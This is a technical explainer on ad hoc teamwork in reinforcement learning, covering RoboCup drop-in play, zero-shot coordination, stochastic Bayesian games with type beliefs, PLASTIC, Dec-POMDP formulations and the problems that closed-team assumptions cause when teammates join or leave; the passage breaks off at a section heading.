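# Ad hoc teamwork in reinforcement learning: the standard formulation and the failure of closed-team assumptions

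## What is ad hoc teamwork?

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that cooperates well with teammates it has never met, without training with them or agreeing on how to play beforehand. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot or a computer program. The designer builds only one agent, the learner, which must work with whatever teammates it gets. Training the whole team together may be impossible when, for example, the robots in it come from different manufacturers, as Ahmed, Brewitt and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction*.

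Robot soccer provides an example of ad hoc teamwork. In the Standard Platform League of RoboCup, an annual robotics competition, everyone uses the same small humanoid robot, so the contest is between programs. Normally one group programs all five robots on a side. From 2013 to 2015 the league also held a drop-in competition, in which each group sent a robot to play alongside robots from other groups (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016, *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition*). Nobody assigned roles. The first robot to walk into its own penalty area counted as the goalkeeper, and a side could easily end up without one. The robots could send each other wireless messages in a standard format, but many had trouble working out where they were on the field, so their reports were often wrong. In 2015, seven of the 27 entrants did not use their teammates' messages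 at all. The robot from the German team B-Human compared each teammate's reports of the ball with its own sightings, and relied on a teammate's reports only after several matches.

Skill at ordinary robot soccer was a poor guide to skill at drop-in play. The 2015 league champion came ninth as a drop-in player, and the correlation between league and drop-in rankings was only 0.30 in 2014 and 0.36 in 2015. Some of this mismatch is probably noise, because each robot played six to eight games in those years and human judges, who were not very consistent, awarded part of the score. The all-star matches are harder to attribute to chance, though there were only two. In 2014 a team of the five best drop-in players lost 4–2 to the champion. In 2015 a similar team lost 5–0, with several robots going for the ball at once. Genter and colleagues suspect that the robots' programmers had made them wary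 of bad teammates, and that the robots could not adjust to good ones.

### The 2010 challenge

The competition grew out of a 2010 paper, *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, in which Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged AI researchers to create an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which every member can contribute. Their model was the human pick-up game, in which a good player can join strangers in a foreign country, watch them for a few minutes and find a useful role. A robot should likewise notice when its team has no goalkeeper and go in goal, or go to the ball more often if its teammates are weaker.

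They also proposed a way to compare two candidates for the job. The evaluator starts with a pool of possible teammates and a set of tasks, and then repeats the following steps:

- Pick a task at random, and draw from the pool a team of at least two agents whose expected score on that task reaches some minimum.
- Remove one member at random.
- Put the first candidate in the empty place and record the team's score, then do the same with the second candidate.

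The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate. The minimum score excludes teams that no newcomer could rescue. The result holds only for that pool of teammates and those tasks, so an agent that wins with one pool may well lose with another. The substitution happens before the task starts, and the procedure makes no provision for open teams, which agents can enter or leave during the task.

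*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for ad hoc teamwork, compared a range of training methods and found that none consistently performed best.

### States, actions and rewards

Much of the recent work on the problem uses reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. The state is the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the ball and all the players. An action is something the agent can do next, such as turn, walk or kick. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. After every step the agent receives a reward, which is a number, such as 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise.

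An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, reaching a goal with a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, to the return, so the agent gets a higher return by reaching it sooner. A reinforcement learning algorithm typically starts from a roughly random policy, lets the agent act, and makes the actions that led to high returns more likely. It repeats this process, often millions of times.

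In a team, the reward depends on what everybody does, so the learner's best policy generally depends on its teammates. The policy that earns the highest return with a given set of teammates is called the best response to them. If the teammates' policies never change and the learner can practise with them for long enough, ordinary reinforcement learning can search for that best response. In ad hoc teamwork, the learner first meets its teammates when the task begins, so it cannot practise with them beforehand.

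### Why training together is not enough

An agent trained with a team until the team plays well can still play badly with strangers. A very small game is enough to show how this happens.

Two players each choose left or right without talking. If they choose the same side, both get 1; otherwise both get 0. Suppose the first player chooses left with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. Their expected reward is

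$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

The expected score increases with $p$ at a rate of $2q - 1$, which is positive whenever $q$ is above one half. So if the second player happens to start out choosing left even slightly more often than right, the first player learns to choose left more often too. That gives the second player more reason to choose left, and this continues until both always choose left and score 1 every time. If the second player had started out favoring right, both would have ended up always choosing right and done just as well. Each outcome is a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if the partners share it.

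A second pair trained separately has an even chance of settling on the other side. If it does, a player from the first pair and a player from the second will score 0 together in every round, although each was perfect with its own partner.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a version with ten levers, where two strangers can expect only 0.1. The paper then lowers one lever's payoff to 0.9. Two sensible strangers should both pull that lever, because it is the only one that stands out. This gives them a sure 0.9, while guessing among the other nine gives about 0.11. Agents trained together to maximise their joint score will not learn to do this, because they can settle on a lever that pays 1 during training.

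The same thing happens in harder games. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. The top score is 25. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with the same method, varying the network design and the random starting point. On average, an agent scored 23.97 with its training partner and 2.52 with one of the other agents. In one pairing, the first agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

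The size of the drop depends a good deal on the training method. When the agents also had to predict whether each of their cards was playable, the score with strangers rose from 2.52 to 17.65. But the problem is common. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, call these arbitrary conventions "handshakes" and note that the best policies for agents trained together commonly contain them.

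### Three assumptions and four subtasks

Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, set out three assumptions that mark off the field.

The first assumption is that there is no prior coordination, so the team cannot assign roles in advance or train together. The learner may still have some general knowledge, for example that a fast player probably makes a good striker, and its teammates may already know one another. The RoboCup competition relaxed this assumption slightly because the organisers fixed a message format beforehand, which was optional in 2013 and compulsory from 2014. Robots that used the format had a common language but no plan agreed in advance.

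The second is that the learner does not control its teammates. It cannot rewrite their policies or change how they communicate. It can influence them only to the extent that their policies respond to what it does. For example, a player who runs into space may draw a pass. Teammates may also learn during the game, but the learner does not control how they do so.

The third is a shared objective. Teammates may also have private goals, provided these do not conflict with the common one. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of soccer players whose contracts pay bonuses for goals or for assists. A forward with a goal bonus may dribble when a pass looks better and still be trying to win. This makes the learner's task harder, because it cannot conclude from a selfish-looking move that a teammate has stopped cooperating.

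The survey also splits the learner's job into four subtasks. The learner must represent what it knows about the task, its own abilities and the teammates it might meet. It must model its current teammates, often by inferring each one's type, the hidden description that determines how a teammate acts. It must choose actions based on that model. Finally, it must adapt to new information, for example when the robot that seemed to be the goalkeeper moves upfield.

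Much of the existing work deals with only some of these, and a choice made for one limits the others. A learner that plans by simulating the game forward needs an explicit model of each teammate to generate that teammate's likely moves. A learner that picks from a library of ready-made policies does not need such models and handles large state spaces better, but the library may have no suitable policy for a new mix of teammates.

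### Two neighbouring problems

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents together and sets all of their policies, whereas in ad hoc teamwork the algorithm sets the policy of only one agent. In *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2020) trained full teams with two multi-agent algorithms, then moved one agent from each into a team of unfamiliar teammates. The agents performed poorly with the new teammates and better with the partners they had trained with. Multi-agent training is still one way to produce the competent teammates that an ad hoc learner needs to practise with.

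Zero-shot coordination is closer to ad hoc teamwork, and the boundary between them is less clear. Mirsky and colleagues treat it as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents always receive the same reward. Hu and colleagues, who formalised it, distinguish the two by other criteria. In their setting, the agent has no time to learn about its partner and plays a policy fixed in advance. It can also assume that the partner's designer was preparing for unfamiliar partners too.

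The second account now seems more useful. *JaxAHT* defines ad hoc teamwork with a single reward for the whole team, so the two problems now differ in what the learner may assume about its partners rather than in whether the reward is shared. Pulling the 0.9 lever is right if the partner has reasoned in the same way. But an ad hoc teammate might be an old program that always pulls the seventh lever. The 0.9 lever then earns nothing, however many rounds the two play, so the learner should watch its teammate and pull the seventh lever too.

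### Level-based foraging

Soccer robots are slow and expensive to experiment with, so researchers mostly use simple simulated games. In level-based foraging, one of the most common, agents move around a grid and collect objects, often drawn as apples. Each agent and object has a level. To collect an object in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), agents must stand next to it, all choose the collect action at the same time, and have levels that add up to at least the object's level.

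Rahman and colleagues use a version with an 8 by 8 grid and levels from 1 to 3. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions, stay put or try to collect an object. Every agent that helps to collect an object receives a reward equal to the object's level. The episode ends when no objects are left, or after 50 steps.

Suppose the learner has level 1 and its only teammate has level 2. Two objects remain, one of level 1 and one of level 3, and the learner has time to reach only one. The level 1 object gives a certain reward of 1. The level 3 object gives a reward of 3, but only if the teammate comes too. Ignoring discounting, the learner should go to the level 3 object if it thinks the teammate has more than a one in three chance of coming. It has to know something about the teammate to estimate that chance, which is why the game suits ad hoc teamwork.

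The reward rule varies between studies and can determine whether the learner benefits from cooperating. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an object is worth its level divided by the sum of all object levels, and the agents that collect it split this reward in proportion to their own levels. If the two objects above are the only ones in the episode, the large one is worth 3/4, of which the learner gets a third, or 1/4. The small one is also worth 1/4, and the learner keeps all of it. Waiting for the teammate therefore earns the learner no more than collecting the small object alone, so a learner that cares only about its own reward has no reason to wait. *The Multi-Robot Warehouse and Level-Based Foraging Environments* also describes a shared-reward setting, in which all agents always get the same reward. Under that rule, the large object is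 again worth three times as much to the learner as the small one, so the learner benefits from cooperating.

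## How is the standard problem defined mathematically?

In the foraging game, whether the learner should go to the large object depended on how likely its teammate was to come too. A mathematical model of the problem has to specify where that probability comes from. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues, 2023) requires such a model to describe how the agents' joint actions affect what the learner observes and the rewards it receives, and to represent the learner's uncertainty about how its teammates choose their actions.

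The stochastic Bayesian game meets both requirements for a team of fixed size. It combines two older models. In Lloyd Shapley's stochastic game (1953), several players act at once, and their joint action moves the game from one state to the next. In John Harsanyi's Bayesian game (1967), each player has private information, called its type.

### The stochastic Bayesian game

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, define the game by these components:

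- **States:** a finite set $S$ with a starting state and some terminal states, where the game ends, such as a foraging grid with no objects left.
- **Players:** a fixed set of $n$ players. Player $i$ is the learner and every other player $j$ is a teammate.
- **Actions:** a finite set $A_j$ for each player. A joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ lists what everybody does in one step.
- **Types:** each player has a type $\theta_j$, which determines both what it wants and how it acts.
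- **Rewards:** $u_j(s, a, \theta_j)$ is what player $j$ receives when the players take joint action $a$ in state $s$.
- **Policies:** $\pi_j(a_j \mid H, \theta_j)$ is the probability that a player of type $\theta_j$ chooses $a_j$ after the history $H$, which is the full record of states and joint actions so far.
- **Transitions:** $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that joint action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$.
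- **Type distribution:** $\Upsilon$ gives the probability of each assignment of types to players.

At every step, the game draws a type assignment from $\Upsilon$, and each player learns only its own type. All players then act simultaneously, receive their rewards and move to the next state. If $\Upsilon$ gives one assignment probability 1, every player keeps the same type throughout and the team is closed. Otherwise, a teammate's type can change between steps, although the number of players stays at $n$.

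A type can be any program that reads the history and returns a probability for each action. A teammate that learns during the game can count as a single type, because its later behaviour is a fixed function of the earlier history. Since any such program is allowed, the set of possible types is infinite, and no learner can consider them all.

The learner observes the state and all agents' past actions, and it has access to the transition probabilities and its own rewards. $\Upsilon$ and the types that actually occur are unknown to the learner, so the designer gives it a list of hypothesised types. An expert can write these by hand, or a program can generate them or learn them from records of earlier games.

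### Beliefs and actions

The learner starts with a prior $P(\theta_j)$, its initial probability that teammate $j$ has type $\theta_j$. After $t$ steps its belief, or posterior, is

$$\Pr(\theta_j \mid H^t) = \frac{P(\theta_j)\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \pi_j(a_j^\tau \mid H^\tau, \theta_j)}{\sum_{\theta_j'} P(\theta_j')\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \pi_j(a_j^\tau \mid H^\tau, \theta_j')}.$$

This is Bayes' rule. The numerator is the prior times the probability that the type would have produced the observed actions, and the denominator makes the beliefs add up to 1. If a type gives probability 0 to any observed action, the learner's belief in that type drops to 0 and stays there. With several teammates, the learner usually treats their types as independent and multiplies the beliefs about each one. The teammates can still react to one another, since each policy depends on the whole history.

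The rule for choosing an action is Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination. It consists of two equations that refer to each other:

$$E(a_i \mid H) = \sum_{\theta_{-i}} \Pr(\theta_{-i} \mid H) \sum_{a_{-i}} Q(a \mid H) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid H, \theta_j)$$

$$Q(a \mid H) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\left[u_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a_i'} E(a_i' \mid H, a, s')\right]$$

The subscript $-i$ denotes every agent except the learner, and $s$ is the latest state in $H$. The second equation gives the joint action value, which is the return the learner expects after a given combination of actions by all agents. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of playing well from the next state. The first equation averages these values over the teammates' possible actions, weighting each possibility by the learner's beliefs. The learner picks the action with the highest $E$.

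When the learner plans ahead, the inner $E$ uses the belief the learner would hold after each imagined step, so an action's value includes the benefit of what it would reveal about a teammate's type. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) first stated the rule with the belief fixed at its current value during planning, which leaves out this benefit. Computing either version exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the number of players and the number of steps the learner looks ahead, so on larger problems programs simulate a sample of possible futures.

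### A choice between two objects

Suppose the learner and its only teammate both have level 1. The grid holds several pairs of objects, and there is time to collect only one from each pair. The larger object in a pair has level 2 and gives the learner a reward of 2, but only if both agents go to it. The smaller one has level 1 and gives the learner a reward of 1 whatever the teammate does. These rewards follow Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's version of the game, without its penalty of 0.01 for all other steps.

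The teammate decides afresh at each pair. A cooperative type goes to the large object with probability 0.9, and a solitary type does so with probability 0.2. If $b$ is the learner's belief that its teammate is cooperative, the teammate will go to the large object with probability

$$0.9b + 0.2(1-b) = 0.2 + 0.7b.$$

Joining therefore has an expected reward of $2(0.2 + 0.7b) = 0.4 + 1.4b$, while the small object gives a guaranteed reward of 1. The learner should join if $b$ is greater than $0.6/1.4 = 3/7$, or about 0.43.

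With an even prior, joining is worth 1.1, so the learner sets off for the large object. The teammate then takes a step towards the small one. A cooperative type does this with probability 0.1 and a solitary type with probability 0.8, so the new belief is

$$b = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = \frac{1}{9}.$$

At the next pair, joining is worth only about 0.56, so the learner should take the small object. One cooperative move by the teammate would not be enough to make the learner join again, because it would raise $b$ only to 0.36. A second in a row would raise it to 0.72. Looking further ahead makes no difference here, because the learner sees which way the teammate goes regardless of which object the learner chooses. It would matter if the teammate reacted to the learner's choices.

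### When beliefs become correct

Albrecht and colleagues proved that the learner's predictions eventually become arbitrarily accurate if the teammates keep their types, the learner's list includes the true types, and the prior gives every type on the list a nonzero probability. Under these conditions, for any $\epsilon > 0$, there is a time after which the true probability of every continuation of the game lies within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the probability the learner assigns to it. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved this in 1993 for repeated games without states. Albrecht and colleagues extended the result by treating the environment as another player whose moves are the state changes.

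The theorem is about predictions, and a learner can predict perfectly without finding out its teammate's type. In one of their examples, the teammate cooperates as long as the learner does. If the learner defects, one type stops cooperating for good with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. Once the teammate has stopped, both types act alike, so the learner gets no further evidence. A learner that never defects gets no evidence either, so it can correctly predict that its teammate will keep cooperating without knowing how risky a defection would be.

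Finding the right type does not guarantee a good return, because the learner's first moves may already have done lasting damage. Albrecht and colleagues tested this in 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each. The learner had ten hypothesised types, one of them correct, and often identified the other player's type within three to five rounds, and in most cases within 20. Different priors still led to different payoffs long afterwards, because they changed the learner's opening moves and the other player adapted to those moves.

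If a teammate's type changes at random, the product in Bayes' rule can leave the posterior undefined. For example, if a teammate is sometimes an "always A" type and sometimes an "always B" type, both types have probability 0 once it has played both actions. Albrecht and colleagues also analysed a version that adds the action probabilities instead of multiplying them. They proved that it learns how often each type occurs if the types eventually stop acting randomly and stop choosing the same actions as one another.

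The two foraging types never meet those conditions. The additive version's belief that the teammate is cooperative settles at about 0.76 when the teammate is permanently cooperative and at 0.28 when it is permanently solitary, whereas the correct values are 1 and 0. The learner would still eventually choose the right object in both cases, because 0.76 is above 3/7 and 0.28 is below it.

### When the true type is missing

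The posterior only compares the hypothesised types with one another. If the list contains a single type, the learner will assign it probability 1 however badly it predicts the teammate's actions, unless the teammate takes an action that has zero probability under that type.

Listing more than one type does not remove the problem. Suppose the teammate goes to whichever object is nearer, and the large object is nearer in 55% of the pairs. The learner's list contains only the cooperative and solitary types. Each move to the large object multiplies the odds that the teammate is cooperative by 4.5, and each move to the small one divides them by 8. After 100 typical pairs, the odds are about 50,000 to 1 that the teammate is solitary. The learner takes the small object every time and earns 1 per pair. A learner given the teammate's rule could average 1.55.

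The harm done by a wrong type depends on the task. Albrecht and colleagues consider a teammate that alternates left, right, left, right, in a game that ends when both players choose the same side. A learner that expects right, left, right, left will choose the wrong side every time, so the game never ends, even though the learner expects to succeed at each step. If the learner instead has two hypotheses, "always right" and a repeating "left, right, right", each is wrong about half the time. But both predict right on the second step, when the teammate does choose right, so the game ends there.

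They also proved that a learner with wrong types finishes as reliably and as quickly as one that knows the true types, provided that both move between equivalent states with the same probabilities. Checking this condition in advance requires the true types, so the check is of little help with an unfamiliar teammate. They propose a statistical test to use during play instead. The learner samples actions from its hypothesis, compares them with what the teammate did, and rejects the hypothesis if the difference is too large. It can then switch to other types or to a cautious default policy.

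In practice, approximate types can be good enough. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested the method in a foraging task with three players and eight objects on a 10 by 10 grid. The teammates could see only five, seven or nine cells, and some of them learned as they played. The learner's four hypothesised types all had unlimited sight, so none was exactly right. With ordinary Bayesian updating, the learner still earned more than twice as much per step, in the tasks it completed, as three learning algorithms that used no hypothesised types. It completed 83% of the tasks, against 73–75% for the others. But its types were close to correct for many of the teammates, since they followed the same rules and differed only in how far they could see.

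### Learning types from past teammates

In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues obtain the hypotheses from experience. Both versions of their method, PLASTIC (Planning and Learning to Adapt Swiftly to Teammates to Improve Cooperation), store knowledge about the learner's past teammates and look for the closest match to the current ones.

PLASTIC-Model stores a model of each past teammate's behaviour. The learner watches the teammate and trains a decision tree, a series of simple tests on features such as the other agents' positions, to predict the teammate's next action. When the learner joins a new team, it keeps a probability for each stored model. To choose an action, it simulates many continuations of the game, drawing one model according to these probabilities for each, and picks the action that does best.

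PLASTIC-Policy stores a policy for playing with each past team, along with a record of those games. For every past team, the learner finds the recorded state most like the one it has just seen and compares what happened next in the two cases. It then follows the policy for the team that matches best. Barrett and colleagues used this version for simulated soccer, where positions are continuous and forward simulation requires too much computation.

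Neither version uses Bayes' rule as it stands, because one wrong prediction could eliminate an otherwise good model. After each action $a$, the learner instead multiplies the weight of model $m$ by

$$1 - \eta\,\bigl(1 - P(a \mid m)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is at most 0.5, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Before the rescaling, even a completely wrong prediction can only halve a weight. In the two-object example with $\eta = 0.5$, one step towards the small object reduces an even belief to 0.38 rather than 1/9.

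This rule can favor a wrong model over the correct one when a teammate acts randomly, although Barrett and colleagues write that it is guaranteed to find the true model if the learner has it. Suppose a teammate goes to the large object in seven pairs out of ten, and the learner has two models, the correct one and one in which the teammate always goes to the large object. With $\eta = 0.5$, ten typical pairs multiply the correct model's weight by $0.85^7 \times 0.65^3$, or about 0.088, and the wrong model's weight by $0.5^3$, or 0.125, so the wrong model's weight rises relative to the correct model's. Bayes' rule would have ruled out the wrong model the first time the teammate went to the small object.

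The main test of PLASTIC-Model was a pursuit game in which four predators try to surround a randomly moving prey. The teammates came from 29 teams that students had written for a class, with no mention of ad hoc teamwork. On a 20 by 20 grid, a learner with four hand-written models, none of them made from the students' programs, helped its team catch the prey 13.36 times in 500 steps. When another copy of the students' own program took the learner's place, the team caught the prey 9.97 times. In another test, the learner built models of 28 of the teams, watching each for 50,000 steps, and then played with the 29th. It again did better than a copy of its teammates, but worse than when it had a model of the team it was playing with.

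A learner using wrong models of its teammates could outperform a copy of the students' own program, which surprised Barrett and colleagues. A copy of a weak player is not hard to beat, though, and much of the gain may come from planning ahead. With one set of hand-written teammates, the learner knew their behaviour exactly and did not have to guess their types, and its team made 14.47 catches, against 2.60 with a copy in its place.

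### The formulation common in 2026

Recent work often starts from a different model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *JaxAHT* uses it, as do *ConventionPlay* (2026) for two-player games and *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) for teams with several controlled agents. "Decentralised" means that each agent chooses actions from its own information, and "partially observable" means that this information may not include the whole state. In a Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

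*JaxAHT* defines a process for $N$ agents. Like the stochastic Bayesian game, the process has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a transition rule. It also has a rule for what each agent observes and a single reward that the whole team shares. Agent $k$'s policy $\pi_k(a_k \mid \tau_k)$ can depend only on $\tau_k$, the history of its own observations and actions.

Let $\pi_e$ be the learner's policy, $\pi_{-e}$ the policies of its $N-1$ teammates, and $J(\pi_e, \pi_{-e})$ the team's expected return when they play together. In this notation, a best response is any policy that satisfies

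$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi_{-e}) \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \pi_{-e}).$$

Finding an exact best response is generally infeasible in large problems, so researchers train a policy with the given teammates and use the result as an estimate.

A Dec-POMDP has no strangers in it. Its usual solution is a policy for every agent, which is joint training again. The unknown teammates come from two additional sets. The learner trains with teammates from a training set, and the researchers then test it with teammates from a separate evaluation set, which it has not met. Its score is

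$$J_{\text{AHT}}(\pi_e) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{-e} \sim \mathcal{P}_{\text{eval}}}\left[J(\pi_e, \pi_{-e})\right],$$

where $\mathcal{P}_{\text{eval}}$ gives the probability of drawing each group of teammates from the evaluation set. Researchers normally make all groups equally likely, so the score is just the mean return.

As with the 2010 evaluation procedure, the result depends on the pool of teammates. In the two-object example, if half the evaluation teammates are cooperative and half are solitary, a learner that always joins averages 1.1 per pair, and one that recognises each type immediately averages 1.4. If nine in ten are cooperative, the averages are 1.66 and 1.72, so a learner that ignores its teammate's type scores almost as well as one that recognises it immediately. Raw returns also vary with the teammates' own ability, and *JaxAHT* corrects for this by dividing each return by an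 estimate of the best response's return.

### Where each formulation puts the uncertainty

In the stochastic Bayesian game, all players see the state and one another's actions, and only the types are hidden. In a Dec-POMDP, the learner may not see everything its teammate does, so it can be unsure what happened as well as what type of teammate it has. If the teammate disappears from view while heading for the small object, the learner may not know whether the teammate reached it or turned back.

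The difference is partly notational. Albrecht and colleagues note that a Dec-POMDP can represent types by making each player's type part of the state that only that player sees. But recent papers usually keep the unknown teammates outside the decision process and draw them from a set.

They also tend to leave out the explicit belief. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) treats the teammate as part of the environment and uses a neural network to map the learner's history directly to actions. Such a network may still have to act as if it computed a belief. To get the highest average return over its training set, it must choose the actions that are best on average over the teammates that could have produced the history so far, weighted by the probabilities Bayes' rule gives with the training frequencies as the prior. After training with equal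 numbers of cooperative and solitary teammates, an ideal network would join at the first pair and afterwards join whenever $b$ was above 3/7, even if no number inside it corresponded to $b$. A real network will only come close to this if it retains enough of the history and the training goes well.

It would also have the problem of the missing type, since a teammate unlike any in the training set is a type the learner never considered. The convergence theorem excludes this problem by assuming that the true type is on the list. A separate evaluation set can measure the problem for the teammates it includes, but it guarantees nothing about others.

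With training, the learner does not need to know the transition probabilities and rewards in advance, because it can learn what it needs through practice. A shared reward means the learner only has to work out how a teammate will pursue the common goal. In the stochastic Bayesian game, a type includes the teammate's goals, so the learner may also have to work out whether a teammate that walks off is incompetent or has other goals. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) points out that the vast majority of existing work assumes a common reward.

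Some methods, such as *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025), combine explicit beliefs with partial observation. *RecBayes* trains a network to estimate, from the learner's own observations and actions, which of several known teams it has joined and which task that team is doing. The learner has a stored policy for each combination and mixes their action probabilities in proportion to its beliefs. Calculating those beliefs exactly would require a table of every state, which is impractical on the paper's larger grids, with up to 970,200 states. The method does not attempt to handle entirely new teammates, so it still depends on the actual team being one of the known teams.

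## What does a closed team hold fixed, and why does that fail?

A stochastic Bayesian game has a fixed number of players, $n$, and a Dec-POMDP has a fixed number of agents, $N$, so neither allows a third agent to enter the foraging grid halfway through an episode. For a long time, few researchers needed a model that allowed this. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of methods for predicting what other agents will do, reports that virtually all the work it covers assumes a constant number of agents that all start at the same time.

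### What makes a team closed

A closed team keeps the same number of agents, the same members and the same types for a whole episode. Different events break these assumptions. If a robot leaves without a replacement, both the number and the membership change. A substitution in soccer changes the membership but not the number. If a robot's gripper breaks and the robot carries on without it, only its type changes.

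Researchers define "closed" differently. Mirsky and colleagues require only a fixed number of teammates, while Rahman and colleagues also require fixed types. In *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call a system closed if the designer controls every agent and the team's composition is fixed, and write that this rarely holds in practice. By their definition, any team with a stranger in it is open, even if nobody joins or leaves. In their formal problem, the team is drawn once, at the start of the episode, so Rahman and colleagues would call it closed. A paper's results for "open" teams may therefore not apply to teams that change during an episode.

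The closed-team assumptions are attractive because they turn teamwork into a problem for a single agent. Nigam (2026), in *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams*, assumes a fixed set of teammates, each with a fixed policy $\pi_j$ that depends only on the current state. The learner can then treat its teammates as part of the environment. If it takes action $a_i$ in state $s$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ is

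$$p(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s).$$

The sum covers everything the teammates might do, weighted by how likely they are to do it. As long as $p$ stays the same, the learner faces an ordinary Markov decision process and can use standard reinforcement learning. An arrival adds a factor to the product, a substitution replaces one, and a change of type changes one. Any of these can change $p$ during the episode, and what the learner has learned about the consequences of its actions may then no longer be true.

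### Assumptions that often come with a closed team

Nigam's model also has a single learner, a state that every agent can see, one reward for the whole team, and new teams drawn from a given list of possible teammates. A team can be closed without any of these features, and researchers have dropped them in various combinations.

*Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents* (Ravula, Alkoby and Stone, 2019) lets a teammate change type, but only to another type on the learner's list. Rahman and colleagues studied teams that agents can enter and leave, first under full observability and later under partial observability. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) drops the assumption that the designer controls only one agent.

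*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* relaxes the assumption that teammates share a goal. In its version of foraging, one agent may want apples and another oranges, so the learner has to judge whether cooperation is worthwhile. In the experiments, the learner has the same single teammate throughout. Relaxing the shared goal is separate from letting the team's membership change, since agents with identical goals can still join or leave.

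The task can change too. *PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agent openness, where agents enter or leave, from task openness, where tasks appear or disappear. In its simulated wildfires, each new fire gives a firefighter another possible action, even if the crew stays the same. The paper also uses the term frame openness for changes in an agent's goals, preferences or capabilities, which are close to changes of type.

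### A fixed number: slots and orders

Many neural networks accept only a fixed number of inputs. To use one with a changing team, the designer can choose a maximum team size, give each agent a slot in the input and put a placeholder in the empty slots. Rahman and colleagues did this for some of the learners they compared with their own method. The input had room for five agents (the learner and four teammates), and −1 marked an absent teammate. They trained the learners in teams of at most three agents and tested them in teams of up to five.

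Suppose the agents fill the slots in order. The last two slots then contain nothing but −1 during training. To see why this matters, take a network that receives one number per agent, its level. A unit in the first layer computes

$$z = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + w_4x_4 + w_5x_5,$$

where $x_k$ is the number in slot $k$, and training adjusts the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$. If $x_5$ is always −1, the last term is always $-w_5$. Adding 10 to both $b$ and $w_5$ would leave every output in training unchanged, so the training data cannot determine $w_5$ on its own. When an agent of level 2 takes the slot, the last term jumps from $-w_5$ to $2w_5$. The size of the jump has nothing to do with how the learner should treat a fifth agent.

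Rahman and colleagues avoided this by giving each new teammate a random free slot, which it kept until it left. Every slot then held real values at some point in training. But at most two of the four teammate slots were full at once during training, whereas all four could be full in the tests. In the larger teams, the padded learners earned less reward than Rahman and colleagues' own method, though padding was not the only difference between them. Padding also leaves no slot for a sixth agent, a limit that Saleh Abadi and colleagues criticise as artificial.

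The order of teammates in the slots causes a separate problem. Three teammates can fill three slots in six orders. The situation on the grid and the learner's best action are the same in all six, but the network receives six different inputs and has to learn the same action for each. With ten teammates there are more than 3.6 million orders. *PIC* (2019) points out that joining all agents' observations into one list imposes an order that affects the output, and *SPECTra* (2025) describes the result as an explosion in the number of possible inputs.

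Newer network designs can still have this problem. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can treat its inputs as an unordered set, but designers often add a learned vector to each input to identify its agent. *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that if they tie this vector to the slot, moving an agent to another slot changes its vector.

A team that trains and plays together can avoid the ordering problem by giving each member a permanent slot. Strangers have no natural slots, so the problem arises even in closed ad hoc teams. Departures make it worse. If A leaves and B and C each move up a slot, a network that keeps a running memory for each slot will attach A's history to B. If B and C keep their slots, the network has to handle gaps in different places. With Rahman and colleagues' random slots, even two teammates can be arranged in 12 ways.

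### Fixed membership: a third lifter arrives

A network that accepts any number of agents in any order would solve both problems, but the learner could still choose poor actions if it assumed that the current agents would stay.

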